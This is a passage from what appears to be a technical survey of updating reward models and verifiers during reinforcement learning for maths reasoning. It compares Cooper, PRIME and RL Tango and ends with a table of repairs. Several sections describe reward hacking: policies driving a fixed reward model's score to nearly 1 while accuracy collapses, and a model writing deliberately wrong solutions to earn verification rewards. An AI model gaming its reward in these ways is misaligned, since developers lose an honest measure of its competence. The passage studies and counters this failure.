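| Math-Verify alone | 57.5% | 42.2% |
| Cooper | 58.0% | 42.7% |

The reported average of 38.9% for Qwen with the fixed reward model does not match the individual scores. With the fixed reward model, accuracy on MATH500 collapsed at around step 120 while the reward jumped to nearly 1. Access to a reference answer did not prevent this, nor did it in some of Huang and colleagues' runs. With Cooper, the reward stayed near 0.5 and accuracy kept improving.

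Updating the reward model clearly prevented the collapse. Its advantage over the checker, about half a point for each policy, is too small to establish from these runs.

Cooper's updates also do nothing to keep the probabilities calibrated, because the loss depends only on the difference between two scores and doesn't change if a constant is added to every score. The reward model's accuracy on stored answers stayed within half a percentage point of 89.7% during training, which suggests little forgetting, but those answers came from other models. The negative examples are altered copies of correct answers rather than the policy's own mistakes, which may be harder to spot.

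### PRIME and RL Tango

Cooper scores whole answers. Two other methods keep a step-level predictor up to date, although they have labels only for final answers.

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, call their method PRIME. It relies on a result from *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) that lets a PRM learn without any step labels. The predictor is itself a language model, π_φ, and its score for an answer is

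r(y) = β log [π_φ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)],

where π_ref is a fixed reference model and β a constant. Training fits σ(r(y)) to the answer's label, 1 or 0. The probability of an answer is a product over its tokens, so r(y) is a sum over them, and each token's term can serve as its reward. A token that π_φ makes twice as probable as π_ref does, for example, adds 0.69β to the answer's log-odds of being right.

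At each training step, the policy writes several answers per question and the program checks them against the answer key. PRIME updates the predictor on these fresh answers before using it to score them, then trains the policy on the token rewards and the answer-key reward together. Labelling individual steps of an answer with rollouts would take about ten times as many samples. Training on the answer-key reward alone took 2.5 times as many samples to learn as much as PRIME, and PRIME's results on hard maths problems were 6.9% better. Cui and colleagues report that updating the predictor during training was crucial to these gains.

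*RL Tango* (2025) uses a verifier that writes out a judgement of each step and then a final verdict. It trains both the policy and the verifier with reinforcement learning, and rewards the verifier mainly when its verdict agrees with the answer key. After a warm-up, it updates the verifier once for every three policy updates. The policy's reward combines the answer key with the verifier's step judgements. Under GRPO, the weight on the step judgements decays from 0.1 to 0.001 to limit reward hacking late in training.

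After 200 steps, the policy averaged 46.1% on five maths benchmarks, compared with 37.0% for GRPO with the answer key alone. Three of the benchmarks have only 30 or 40 problems each, but accuracy also rose by about 7 points on the two larger ones. In a separate letter-manipulation test, a policy trained with a frozen verifier did not improve for 20 steps and ended below plain GRPO because the verifier's early judgements were poor.

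*RL Tango* also compares its method with PRIME, using the same base model and data for both. PRIME averaged 44.8%, while RL Tango reached 46.1% after 200 steps and 49.5% after 300. The lead at 200 steps is small for benchmarks of this size, and RL Tango uses extra computing power to write a judgement of every answer.

| | Cooper | PRIME | RL Tango |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor | Classifier that reads a reference answer | Language model with token-level scores | Language model that writes judgements |
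| Source of labels | Answers that the checker accepts, and altered copies | Answer key, on the policy's own answers | Answer key, on the policy's own answers |
| Predictor updates | Every step | Every step, before scoring | Once per three policy steps |
| Policy's reward | Predictor only | Predictor and answer key | Predictor and answer key |
| Gain over the checker or key alone | About 0.5 points | 6.9% | 9.1 points |
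| What the predictor's training favours | Correct order within a pair | Accurate probabilities, on selected questions | The likelier verdict |

The last row matters to anyone who wants to use the predictor's scores after training. PRIME's loss rewards accurate probabilities, but it is computed on only part of the data. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), PRIME keeps only questions whose sampled answers include both right and wrong ones. Suppose a policy always solves 40% of questions, never solves 20%, and solves the remaining 40% half the time. Its base rate is 60%, but only 50% of the answers used to train the predictor are right.

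RL Tango's verifier has a different problem, because its training rewards agreement with the answer key. Suppose answers of a certain kind are right 60% of the time. A verifier that always accepts them agrees with the key 60% of the time, while one that accepts them 60% of the time agrees only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. Training therefore pushes the verifier towards always accepting such answers, so its acceptance rate doesn't estimate the probability that they are right. All three predictors need recalibration before a developer can use their scores as probabilities.

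### When policy and predictor shape each other's training

Co-training creates a feedback loop because the predictor trains on the policy's answers and its scores then change the policy's next answers. Some of the resulting failures are unrelated to the errors of a frozen predictor.

In early versions of RL Tango, most of the policy's answers were wrong, and the verifier quickly learned to reject everything. RL Tango fixes this by weighting each answer in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of answers in its class, right or wrong. If 20% of answers are right, each right answer counts twice as much as a wrong one. In a predictor that outputs probabilities, the same weighting would double the predicted odds that an answer is right. A true probability of 0.20 would be predicted as 0.33, so the outputs would need correcting afterwards.

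*$V_1$* (2026) trains a single model both to solve problems and to verify solutions, using the same fresh answers for both. The model can then earn verification rewards by writing obviously wrong solutions. *$V_1$* prevents this by training verification only on pairs with at least one right solution. It also rewards only scores close to 0 or 1, to make the model give a clear verdict. This rules out calibrated scores for doubtful answers, because a score of 0.6 earns no reward even when the answer has a 60% chance of being right.

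*RLAnything* (2026) updates the tasks as well as the policy and the reward model. It proves that the reward model's training signal becomes unbalanced when the policy almost always succeeds or almost always fails at a task, and it adjusts task difficulty to avoid both extremes. A developer who cannot change the tasks can choose questions of medium difficulty, but then has to recalibrate the predictor on the full range of questions.

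### Why not use the answer key as the reward?

Retraining a predictor requires knowing which answers are right, and a developer who knows that could reward the policy directly, as much of the field has done. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* describes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as replacing the learned reward model with a checker, partly to prevent reward hacking. Cooper's co-trained predictor barely beat the checker, which supports rewarding the policy directly. When a complete answer key is available and takes almost no effort to apply, it should be the main reward.

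PRIME and RL Tango already follow this advice. Both use the key to reward the policy, and the predictor adds information the key lacks about which steps helped. A predictor is also useful after training, for deciding which answers to trust when users ask questions that have no key.

The objection is weakest where labels are partial or slow to collect. If an expert needs ten minutes to grade a proof, grading all 25,600 answers in a run as short as Agnihotri and Kapoor's would take about 4,300 hours. Five rounds of 400 labels would take about 330 hours, and the predictor could score the remaining answers. Four hundred labels per round may be enough to refit a probe, but a full reward model probably needs more.

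Labels can also correct the policy's training without changing the predictor. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) trained a language model against a fixed, imperfect verifier, and the reward rose while correctness fell. A correction based on audits of the verifier reversed this trend. If the verifier makes only a few kinds of error, auditing it could take fewer resources than retraining it.

### Matching the repair to the failure

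The table lists the least demanding repair that is likely to be adequate for each failure. The label counts are rough and exclude the 400 or so labelled answers needed to test the result.

| What the developer finds | Cheapest adequate repair | New data |
|---|---|---|
| Scores are too high or too low, but AUROC has not fallen | Platt scaling or the base-rate correction | 100 to 200 labels |
| Scores are too low on easy questions and too high on hard ones | A separate correction for each group | 100 to 200 labels per group |
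| The predictor overrates the answers that it selects | Recalibration on selected answers | 100 to 200 labels on selected answers |
| A probe's scores on stored finished answers have moved | A new threshold, or a probe refitted on the stored answers' new hidden states | None |
| An outcome reward model ranks worse, and the effective number of old labels is still high | Importance weighting | None |
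| An outcome reward model ranks worse, and the effective number of old labels is low | Retraining on old and fresh answers, then recalibration | Probably thousands of labels |
| A value model or PRM still predicts the old policy's success rate | Refitting on the successor's results, or for whole questions a model such as V0 that reads the policy's record | Fresh rollouts, or about 256 marked answers for V0 |
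| The policy exploits the predictor, and a complete answer key exists | The key as the main reward | None |
| The policy exploits the predictor, and labels are partial or expensive | A return to the last good checkpoint, then retraining in rounds with old answers mixed in | Several hundred labels per round or more |
| A co-trained predictor gives every answer the same verdict | Balanced right and wrong answers in its training, then recalibration | None beyond the labels already in use |
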